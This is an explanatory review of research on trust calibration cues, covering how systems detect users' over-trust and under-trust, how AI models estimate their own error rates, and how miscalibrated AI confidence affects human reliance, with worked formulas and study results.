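# Trust calibration cues: how AI systems detect and correct over-trust and under-trust

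## Over-trust, under-trust and cues that appear only when needed

A trust calibration cue is a signal from an automated system meant to make its user reconsider how much to rely on it. It can be a warning, a request to check a result, an explanation, a forced pause, or the return of the task to the user. Designers use these cues because people often rely on automation more than its performance justifies, or less, and because that performance changes with conditions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on the problem back to the computer-based decision aids and nuclear power plants of the 1980s. That research now extends to partly automated cars and AI chatbots.

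*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes an experiment in a drone simulator, where people look for potholes in pictures of a road. At each stop, they can check the picture themselves or leave it to the drone's automatic inspector. In clear weather the inspector is right nine times in ten, which is better than people manage, so it makes sense to rely on it. In a storm, the pictures turn dark and foggy and the inspector is right only half the time, while people can still judge most of the pictures correctly by eye. Someone who keeps using the inspector during the storm is over-trusting it.

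### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Calibration concerns one part of this attitude, the user's belief about how well the system will do the task. Observers can't see that belief directly, but they can see reliance, which is behaviour such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting an answer.

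People are more likely to rely on a machine they trust, but other factors also affect whether they use it. An operator may trust a controller but lack the time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because they are too busy to do the work themselves. People with little trust in a machine and high confidence in their own ability tend to do the work by hand.

Calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Over-trust is trust above that level, and under-trust, which they call "distrust", is trust below it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the corresponding failures of use their standard names in *Humans and automation*. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation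 system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also blame designers and managers, using the term "abuse" for automating a function without considering how this affects the people left working alongside it.

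Over-trust means expecting a system to be right more often than it is, so a person's level of trust alone can't show whether they over-trust it. Someone who expects the drone's inspector to be right 90% of the time in clear weather has high trust, and is correct. If the storm lowers their expectation to 60%, they trust the inspector less but are now over-trusting it, because it is right only 50% of the time in those conditions.

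Averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose clear and stormy weather are equally common. A person who always expects 70% will be right about the inspector overall, but will under-trust it on every clear day and over-trust it in every storm. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" to mean how closely trust follows such moment-to-moment changes in capability. The user needs to track the system's situational reliability, meaning its chance of success at this task under present conditions.

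Over-reliance is a narrower idea than over-trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A user who rightly believes a system is 90% reliable, and therefore accepts everything it produces, will over-rely on one answer in ten without over-trusting. Accepting everything may even be the best policy if checking takes a lot of effort. Raees and Papangelis object to using trust ratings, or simple rates of agreement with the AI, as evidence of good use because neither separates acceptance of right answers from acceptance of wrong ones.

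Calibration can mean lowering a user's trust as well as raising it. Lee and See's first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." According to Mehrotra and colleagues, research on calibrating trust grew more slowly than research on promoting it, and a designer whose product needs users has an obvious reason to promote trust. A calibration cue has to be able to steer a user away from the automation when it is unreliable and, just as readily, back to it when it is reliable.

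### Two measures: d′ and confidence calibration

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", comes from signal detection theory. It measures how well an inspector, human or machine, tells signals (here potholes) from noise (sound road):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along the normal curve. An inspector that flags 84% of the real potholes and 16% of the sound stretches has a d′ of about 2. One that flags both at the same rate has a d′ of zero and does no better than chance. Okamura and Yamada set their automatic inspector's d′ to 1.8 in good weather and 0.1 in bad. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the inspector's ability. Potholes appeared at roughly three stops in ten, so an inspector that never reported one would be right about 70% of the time despite having no ability to detect them.

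Trust calibration, a property of the user, is distinct from confidence calibration, a property of the system. A system's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. If the confidence is poorly calibrated, users who take it at face value will be misled. Even perfect calibration may not help them much. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but that figure doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

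### Constant displays

The most direct remedy is to show users continuously how reliable the machine is. In an early test of this idea, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice building up on the aircraft in flight. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated reading of its confidence in its ability to do the task.

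The pilots with the updated reading had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The updated reading helped them decide whether to follow the advice each time, which an overall figure could not do. The experiment therefore supports giving pilots situational rather than average information. It does not show whether a constant display is the best way to deliver it, because every pilot had some information about reliability and none received a cue only at moments of risk.

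Telling people how reliable a system is may not change how much they rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved users' sense of its reliability but did little to change their willingness to take its advice. In Okamura and Yamada's simulator, a gauge showed the inspector's decline throughout the storm, but people who had only the gauge did not significantly change how often they used the inspector. Okamura and Yamada suggest that these users saw the reading but did not work out what it implied for their next choice.

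### The trap of missing evidence

Miscalibrated trust can persist because the evidence people use to revise their trust depends on how they behave. Okamura and Yamada, drawing on a 2003 literature review by Adams and colleagues for the Canadian defence research agency, describe a dilemma in which users won't change their behaviour until they get new evidence, which they can't get while they keep behaving the same way.

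Lee and See had described the same loop, most clearly for under-trust. An operator who does not trust a controller leaves it off, so they never see it perform well and their trust does not grow. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover after a machine's reliability improves. With over-trust, people monitor the automation less often, so they may miss its occasional faults and come to trust it more. The person in the fog who delegates every picture never inspects one independently, and so does not find out when the automatic inspection is wrong.

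How hard the trap is to escape depends on the kind of automation. Lee and See point out that a person can learn about a system that merely highlights possible targets, at no risk, by watching it while ignoring its suggestions. But a person can learn what an automatic pump controller can do only by letting it run the pump. Some errors are also obvious enough to correct a user's trust, as when a navigation app leads a driver into a dead end. The trap is worst where errors stay hidden, as with a pothole that nobody reports or a false statement in a fluent summary.

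A triggered cue is meant to break the loop from outside. The system shows it only when it detects a risk or a mismatch between the user's reliance and the conditions. Because the cue appears alongside a particular choice, users may connect it with that choice more easily than they would a gauge that is always on screen. But the system must get the timing right. A triggered cue is a kind of alarm, and Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. A missing cue could also do harm if users have come to assume that its absence means there is no problem.

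### The loop in four steps

To show a cue at the right time, a system has to go through four steps and then repeat them as conditions change:

1. Estimate how far the user is relying on the system, usually from choices such as accepting an answer or switching to manual control.
2. Estimate the system's situational reliability.
3. Compare the two and decide whether the difference is large enough to matter. In Okamura and Yamada's formal test, the system's reliability is set against the user's own ability at the task.
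4. Respond, with a cue to the user or a change in what the system does.

Many deployed systems carry out only some of these steps. A chatbot with a permanent notice that it can make mistakes skips the first three and carries out only the fourth. A car that sounds an alert when the driver looks away estimates the driver's attention, but may ignore how well the car is handling the road at that moment. The icing display carried out the second step and left the comparison to the pilot.

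Research prototypes that join all four are rare as well, which is why Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built one: a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their program keeps two running numbers between 0 and 1. H estimates the user's trust, mostly from whether the user accepts or rejects each answer, with a small weight for the user's own ratings. M estimates the system's trustworthiness from evidence about its answers. The program then computes the gap:

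Δ = H − M

The program classifies a user as over-trusting if the gap rises above a threshold (0.06 for legal tasks, 0.08 for hiring), and as under-trusting if it falls below the negative of that threshold. It shows over-trusting users a warning to verify the output, and under-trusting users a message that the system generally performs well and can save effort.

One session on a legal task shows how quickly a user can move from under-trust to over-trust. The user began at H = 0.658 against M = 0.925, which is under-trust by 0.267. A flawed answer lowered M to 0.730. The user's trust then rose to 0.876 and a second flaw lowered M to 0.492, leaving the user over-trusting by 0.384. One step later, after the user had rated the flawed answer, H fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to 0.158. Part of the 0.384 gap was due to timing, because the program lowered M before the user had seen the answer.

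The prototype also shows how hard the second step is. Human observers planted the flaws and graded their severity by hand, so the program was not detecting its own errors. The starting value of 0.925 was the language model's average score on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam-style questions, not a measure of its reliability in the specific situation. As a result, all 15 sessions started in "under-trust" before the user had done anything.

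The fourth step worked little better. When the fixed warning appeared by itself, the trust estimate did not change on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Correcting the answer narrowed the gap in all six over-trust cases, but largely because the scoring counts a correction as evidence in the system's favour and so raises M. Even so, a system can close the gap by improving its own work, without persuading the user of anything. The study had no comparison group, so its results describe how this program behaved and are weak evidence about users in general.

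Trust calibration assumes that someone could, at least in principle, establish whether the system was right. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers have applied it well beyond the cases where that assumption holds. Its example is a hiker at a fork who follows an AI tool's advice to take the shorter path. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about when choosing a path.

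Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a goal for "small-world" problems, such as potholes or ice on a wing, where the options and possible outcomes are known. They object to it for "large-world" problems, where people are still working out what they want and the AI's advice may change their goals, and with them the standard for judging that advice. If a chatbot user is wondering whether to leave a job, for example, a trust gap computed for that conversation would depend on the standard of correctness the designer had chosen.

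## Detecting that a user relies too much or too little

A program can record each time a user accepts its answer or does the task by hand, but it can't record the belief behind the choice. Okamura and Yamada avoid the problem by asking a narrower question than whether the user's trust is accurate: did the user give the task to whichever of the two, person or machine, was more likely to get it right? Their test uses four probabilities:

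- P_auto is the system's chance of doing the task correctly under present conditions.
- P_man is the user's chance of doing it correctly by hand.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto, in other words their trust.
- P̂_man is the user's estimate of P_man, in other words their self-confidence.

On the plain definition, a user over-trusts the system when P_trust is greater than P_auto. Since P_trust is so hard to measure, Okamura and Yamada put a pair of conditions in its place:

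Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

The first condition in each pair concerns what the user believes, and the second concerns what is true. The program infers the belief from the user's choice, since someone who presses "auto" presumably thinks the system is more likely to succeed than they are. It therefore doesn't need a figure for P_trust, only an estimate of whether P_man or P_auto is larger. Choosing "auto" when P_man is larger counts as over-trust, and choosing "manual" when P_auto is larger counts as under-trust. In the simulated storm, the drone's inspector was right 50% of the time and people working by hand were right 86% of the time, so every choice of "auto" counted as over-trust.

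This definition misses any mistaken belief that doesn't lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a user expects a system to be right 99% of the time, but it is right only 80% of the time, and the user would manage only 75% alone. They greatly overrate the system, but "auto" is still the better choice, so the test detects no problem. That is reasonable if the user can only delegate the task or do it by hand, but it is a serious gap if they can also check the result, because someone who expects 99% accuracy has little reason to check, even though one answer in five is wrong.

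The test can also flag users who have low self-confidence rather than too much trust. For example, a user may know that the inspector is right half the time in a storm, but wrongly believe that they would do worse themselves. They choose "auto" and the program flags them, even though their trust in the inspector is accurate. A flag guarantees over-trust only when users judge their own ability correctly (P̂_man = P_man), because a flagged user's P_trust is then above P_man, which is above P_auto. Okamura and Yamada tried to set people's self-confidence by telling them that manual inspection succeeds about 75% of the time. That figure was too low, though still well above the inspector's 50%.

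### From single choices to a pattern

One questionable choice may be a slip or an experiment, so Okamura and Yamada's program waits for a second before it responds. It flags each choice of "auto" made while P_man exceeds P_auto. It then shows a cue only if the present choice has a flag and at least one of the previous two does as well. Here is how the rule would treat an invented run of choices after a storm begins:

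| Stop in the storm | Choice | Flag | Flag at either of the previous two stops | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | auto | yes | no | no |
| 2 | manual | no | yes | no |
| 3 | auto | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | manual | no | yes | no |
| 5 | manual | no | yes | no |
| 6 | auto | yes | no | no |
| 7 | auto | yes | yes | yes |

The user gets a cue at the third stop because of the flag at the first. Two manual inspections then clear the record, so choosing "auto" at the sixth stop triggers no cue. A user who chose "auto" at every third stop would never see a cue, even though an inspector no better than chance would be doing a third of the work.

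Waiting also delays the first cue, but the length of the delay in the experiment is uncertain because the article is inconsistent. The rule as printed allows a cue at the second stop of the storm. According to the article's text, the first possible cue comes at the fourth stop, but the results table includes cues at the third.

Okamura's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), adds a second set of flags for under-trust. These mark when the user chooses "manual" even though the system is the better inspector, and the same three-stop rule applies to them.

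Steering a vehicle doesn't divide into separate choices like this. In another of the dissertation's experiments, people guide a drone along a course and can take over from the autopilot at any moment by pressing a cursor key. Every 0.12 seconds the program records b = 1 if the autopilot is steering and b = 0 if the user is. It then averages the latest 100 samples, which cover 12 seconds:

B = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀₀) / 100

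If B is above 0.5, the program treats the user as relying on the autopilot. Otherwise it treats them as flying by hand. It then compares P_man with P_auto as before.

The average filters out brief corrections. A single key press gives the user control for 1.5 seconds, or about 12 samples, which lowers B only from 1 to 0.88. A user who has been on autopilot must steer for six seconds before B falls to 0.5 and the program counts them as flying by hand.

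Because of that lag, the program can cue users to reconsider a choice they have already changed. If a storm breaks while the autopilot is steering, B is already 1 and the program detects over-trust at once. If the user responds by taking over, the program still classes them as over-trusting for six more seconds. The three-stop rule avoids this because a manual choice in a storm never brings up a cue. Okamura chose the 12-second window to suit the bends of this course, so other tasks would need their own windows.

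### Users with other reasons for choosing

Both versions assume that users choose whichever option they think is more accurate. People also use automation to save time or effort, or to free their attention for something else. Even in the pothole task, Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15, so a user in a hurry had a reason to choose "auto" that had nothing to do with trust. To allow for such motives, Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the user's ability by a coefficient, γ (gamma), for how willing the user is to do the task by hand:

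P′_man = γ × P_man

Suppose P_man is 0.8 and P_auto is 0.6. Choosing "auto" would normally count as over-trust. If the user is busy with something else and γ is 0.7, the adjusted P_man is 0.56, which is below P_auto, so the choice no longer counts as over-trust. A γ above 1 represents someone who likes doing the task. If P_auto is 0.9 and P_man is 0.8, a driver who enjoys driving and chooses manual control stops counting as under-trusting once γ passes 1.125. Okamura and Yamada suggest finding γ by experiment, varying the factors that influence the choice and observing when people switch.

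The problem with γ is that every preference counts as a good reason. A driver who badly wants to read their messages would get a low γ, and therefore fewer warnings, when other people on the road need that driver to pay attention.

Okamura's dissertation offers a more general version that could handle this case. It replaces P_auto and P_man with expected utilities, which weight the value of each outcome by its probability:

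EU = (chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of failure)

With success worth 1 and failure worth 0, this reduces to the original test. If the same driver, with P_man at 0.8 and P_auto at 0.6, values reading messages at an extra 0.3, automated driving scores 0.9 against 0.8 for manual driving, so the program raises no flag. If failure means a crash worth −10, automated driving scores −3.1 and manual driving −1.2, so the program raises the flag. Someone still has to decide what a crash and a message are worth, and Okamura tested neither γ nor the utility version on users.

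### Estimating what the user can do

In the drone experiments, the researchers set P_auto themselves and could measure P_man in advance. Before one experiment, 32 people inspected the pictures without automatic help. They were right 83% of the time in clear weather, when the automatic inspector would score 88%, and 79% of the time in the storm, when it would score 50%.

These group averages are better for detecting over-trust than under-trust. In the storm, people outperformed the inspector by so much that the average is a safe guide for nearly everyone. In clear weather, the inspector led by only five percentage points, while individual scores had a standard deviation of 15. Part of that spread is luck, but some people were probably better than the inspector, and the test would misclassify them as under-trusting when they were right to rely on their own judgment.

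Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimate a particular person's chance of being right about a particular case. Their task is to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The method has four steps:

1. The user judges 20 cases without help.
2. The program fits a decision tree to those judgements and turns it into if-then rules that imitate the user.
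3. The user edits the rules to match how they actually decide.
4. For each new case, the program finds ten similar cases with known answers, applies the user's rules to them, and works out how often the rules are right.

Closer cases count for more. A case at distance d from the new one gets a weight w = 2 / (2 + d), and the program treats the remaining weight as a coin toss:

Estimated P_man = average of [w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5]

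If the rules are right on eight of the ten cases and every case is at a distance of 0.5, each weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.74. If the cases were less similar, the estimate would be closer to 0.5.

In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated with actual accuracy at 0.48, which is useful but far from precise. Ma and colleagues then looked at cases where only the person or only the AI was right. Choosing whichever had the higher estimated chance of being right gave the correct answer 76.4% of the time. Relying on the AI whenever its confidence passed 70%, and on the person otherwise, gave the correct answer 66.7% of the time.

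Ma and colleagues found in a small study that people's stated confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy, so asking people how sure they are, though simpler, may be unreliable. The finding also weakens the link between choices and trust in Okamura and Yamada's test, because some of the people it flags for over-trust may have misjudged their own ability rather than the machine's.

Ma and colleagues put the estimates to use in a larger experiment, with 289 people in five groups. Three groups received help that depended on who was more likely to be right:

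- One group saw both estimates next to the AI's answer.
- Another had to decide before seeing the AI's answer whenever the person had the better chance.
- The last saw no answer at all in those cases, only the AI's explanation.

These three groups were right 75% to 77% of the time, compared with 72% for both people who saw only the AI's confidence and people who worked alone. Only the group that had to decide first did significantly better than the group that saw only the AI's confidence. The three groups agreed less often with wrong advice but no more often with right advice, so the experiment supports using the method to reduce over-reliance, but not under-reliance. Of the 59 people who saw the estimates, 14 doubted that the program could judge their ability.

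The method requires solved cases similar to the new one and users who decide by something like rules. Both are easy to find when every case consists of the same five facts, but much harder to find when someone asks a chatbot about a contract and then about a recipe.

### A gap between two scores

Okamura limits the choice-based test to tasks that the user and the system can both do, so it makes no sense for a passenger in a fully driverless car or for someone asking a chatbot to translate from a language they can't read. CRiDiT, the prototype by Ding and colleagues, leaves out the user's ability and returns to the plain definition of over-trust. It bases its diagnosis only on the gap between H, its score for the user's trust, and M, its score for the system's trustworthiness.

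The trust score starts from a questionnaire and then depends mainly on how many answers the user has accepted (r) and rejected (s). This part of the calculation works out as:

(r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

Here a is the assumed starting probability that the user accepts an answer. With a at 0.5, a user who has accepted four answers and rejected one scores 5/7, or about 0.71. This score summarises the user's behaviour so far and does not measure how often the user expects the system to be right.

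The trustworthiness score is calculated by dividing belief between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", then adding half of the undecided share to the trustworthy share. Every session began with 0.85 trustworthy and 0.15 undecided, for a starting score of 0.925. A flaw adds evidence that is 0.7 untrustworthy, 0.1 trustworthy and 0.2 undecided, before adjustments for its severity. Ding and colleagues chose these numbers because they gave plausible results in a pilot, and did not derive them from data on errors. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that H and M are comparable, although the method depends on subtracting one from the other.

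A human observer graded the evidence for M, so the score reflects that observer's opinion of the system, and the study can't show how accurately a program would detect over-trust on its own. If a user noticed an error that the observer had not recorded, H might fall while M stayed the same, and the program could classify this as a change in the user's calibration. The system could also be blamed for poor answers to users' confusing requests.

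Across 15 sessions, the program logged 144 steps. It classed 55 as over-trust, 48 as under-trust and 41 as well calibrated, so it found a problem in 72% of them. Ding and colleagues identify three ways the prototype departed from its design.

One was to start M from a general benchmark score, which classified every session as under-trust from the outset, even though users rated their willingness to trust the chatbot at 5 out of 7 on average. Ding and colleagues recommend either starting M from the system's record on similar tasks or making no diagnosis until there is some evidence.

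The thresholds were meant to make the program most sensitive where mistakes are most serious. Legal tasks had the lowest threshold, but the program found a problem on only 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for finance, because the gaps in legal sessions were smaller. A threshold of 0.06 has no fixed meaning when the scores have no common scale. Ding and colleagues calculate that the threshold would have to be about 0.15 for only half of all steps to trigger a response.

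The prototype also matched the wrong remedies to its diagnoses. It was designed to give explanations when users over-trusted, but explanations that only added background tended to raise the user's trust and left M unchanged. These explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases of over-trust, while corrections, which raise M, narrowed it in six of six.

### Inferring trust from the interaction history

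CRiDiT asked its users for ratings throughout, which few people would put up with in everyday use. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether a program could infer a user's trust from the interaction history alone. In its experiments, people answered 30 questions, each first alone and then with an AI's advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

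These ratings are worth predicting because they are closely related to what users do next. When a user and the AI disagreed, the user was more likely to switch to the AI's answer if their last rating was high. Across the levels of trust, the correlation between rating and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95. The researchers then use the ratings to decide when to offer explanations or impose pauses.

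They built five estimators of trust, using 45 sessions to train or adjust them and another 30 sessions, with 900 interactions, to test them. One of the simplest keeps a running score that moves towards +1 when the AI is right and towards −1 when it is wrong:

New score = k × (+1 or −1) + (1 − k) × old score

The constant k controls how quickly older events lose weight in the score. If k is 0.3 and the AI is right twice, the score rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.51. One mistake then lowers it to 0.06, so recent events can outweigh a longer record.

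Srinivasan and Thomason use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, to measure how well each estimator detects moments of low or high trust. Precision is the share of the estimator's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it detects.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user's trust is low at 20 moments in a session. A program that reports low trust 20 times and is right 10 times has a precision and a recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5. Half of its cues would be mistaken, and it would miss half of the moments that called for one. On the 30 test sessions, no estimator did better than that:

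| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for low trust | F1 for high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.345 | 0.458 | 0.345 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's unaided accuracy | 0.248 | 0.500 | 0.382 |
| Running score of right and wrong answers | 0.434 | 0.447 | 0.495 |
| Running score weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.430 | 0.423 | 0.486 |
| Trained regression model | 0.509 | 0.498 | 0.392 |

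An F1 of 0.5 may not show any ability to detect low trust, because the score depends on how common low trust is. If trust were low a third of the time, a program that always reported low trust would also score 0.5. The conditions were also favourable, because the estimators received data after every question on whether the AI had been right, which is rarely available to a chatbot or a medical assistant.

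The four simple estimators use the AI's record, sometimes compared with the user's, and ignore whether the user accepted its advice. It is unclear whether a program that also tracked users' choices, as Okamura and Yamada's does, would do better. Even a perfect estimate of trust would not be enough to identify over-trust without knowing how reliable the AI was. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

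## Whether the AI can predict its own errors

In the drone experiments, the researchers set the automatic inspector's reliability, so the program always had correct information about whether to rely on the inspector. A system in ordinary use has to estimate its own chance of being right, and its cues can be no better than that estimate. The system warns users about correct answers if the estimate is too low and misses errors if it is too high. These confident errors are the most serious failure of a calibration cue, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from correct answers.

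### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error is a common measure of confidence calibration, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. An error of 0.1 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

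Discrimination means giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A system that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. A cue based on its confidence would therefore appear on every answer or on none.

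A model can also be badly calibrated but still rank problems usefully by its chance of solving them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability and then spent almost three weeks working on them. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model had given these an average chance of 62%, but it settled only nine of them, or 10%. Its calibration error was 0.51 and its AUROC was 0.71. It settled three of the eight problems it had rated at 80–89%, and only two of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%. With nine successes the AUROC is imprecise, but a mathematician with limited time would still do better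 to start with the problems the model rated highest.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With enough past results, a designer can adjust the model's confidence scores to match how often it was right, so that a score of 82% is treated as roughly 38%. This adjustment doesn't change how the answers rank, so it can't help where right and wrong answers have the same scores.

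### Where the estimates come from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. When the answer must be one of a few labels, a program can read the model's confidence from these probabilities. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen label by the total for all the permitted labels:

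Confidence in A = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

This works less well for free text, because there are many ways to word the same answer. Xie and colleagues therefore ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

Confidence = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. Across five open models and seven sets of questions, these two methods gave average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81. Both need the model's probabilities, which companies that sell the leading models often withhold.

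Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If eight answers out of ten match, the confidence is 80%. This takes several times as much computing, but it can give better-calibrated figures. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests models on picking out names in financial text and reports a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.12 for the share of matching answers, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for confidence based on output probabilities. If a model makes the same mistake every time, this method gives the wrong answer high confidence.

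The simplest method, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the model how confident it is as a percentage. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after answering. On mathematics questions, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was 0.50 (chance level) before it answered and 0.79 afterwards. This is a problem for cues meant to help people decide whether to delegate a task, because the system must give them before it has done the work.

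A designer can also train a separate program to predict an AI's errors. The predictor learns from past cases marked right or wrong, and it often uses the AI's internal activity as well as its output. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.83 for such predictors on computer code. The models' own confidence scored 0.64 to 0.67 for one model and 0.54 to 0.57 for another.

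Finally, a system can use what its designers know about its operating conditions. The drone's inspector is right half the time in a storm, so a weather sensor is enough to trigger a warning. Because the sensor doesn't depend on the inspector's confidence, it can catch situations where that confidence is misplaced. But it can only indicate the inspector's average accuracy in those conditions, not which storm pictures the inspector will get wrong.

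Some conditions in which an AI tends to err are hard to detect without solving the task itself. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier recognised 99% of ships but only 50% of airplanes. A rule to warn users whenever the classifier labels an image as an airplane would miss the airplanes it mistakes for something else.

### Why better systems can give less credible warnings

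Suppose an error detector catches 80% of a system's errors and wrongly flags 10% of its correct answers. What its warnings are worth depends on how often the system is wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, the results would be:

| System's accuracy | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | All warnings | Share justified | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 170 | 47% | 20 |
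| 99% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 107 | 7% | 2 |

The detector is equally good in both rows. The better system simply makes fewer errors to catch, while its more numerous correct answers produce slightly more false alarms. In general:

Share justified = (errors × catch rate) / (errors × catch rate + correct answers × false-alarm rate)

Someone who checks every warning from the 99% system will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 107. They may reasonably conclude that the warnings aren't worth reading, and so miss the eight that flag real errors. For these warnings to be as credible as those from the 90% system, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% while still catching 80% of errors, which would mean raising its d′ from 2.1 to 3.2.

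Even the detector in this example is better than most that researchers have measured on language models. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 2.1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 that caught 80% of errors would also flag about 36% of correct answers. Only about 20% of its warnings would be correct for a system that is right 90% of the time, and about 2% for one that is right 99% of the time.

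A designer can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector will then miss more errors. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does compared with an interruption.

### What a poor estimate does to users

People seem to be bad at noticing when a system's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each guess, they saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

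Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right and acted on it. The overconfident AI led people to accept wrong advice more often (misuse), and the underconfident AI led them to reject right advice more often (disuse). Both groups gained less from the AI than the group with the well-calibrated one.

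An error of only ten points in the number an AI states can matter if it changes whether the AI or the person looks more capable. People averaged 65% on these photos without help, so an AI that states 60% looks worse than a typical person and one that states 70% looks better, although the two AIs are equally accurate.

Li and colleagues then ran the experiment again with 126 people and told them about the problem. Before ten practice photos, a notice explained that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During the practice, people also learned whether each of their answers was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. In the 30 photos that followed, however, their results hardly improved:

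| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 60% | yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% | no | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 70% | yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | no | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 80% | yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Among people who used the overconfident AI, misuse fell by about ten points but disuse rose by seven, and accuracy didn't change significantly. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as good as before. People who used the underconfident AI also trusted its answers less, even though the notice should have raised their opinion of it.

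The notice's wording may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The notice and the feedback also came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, it suggests that warning users about an AI's unreliable confidence is a poor substitute for making that confidence reliable.

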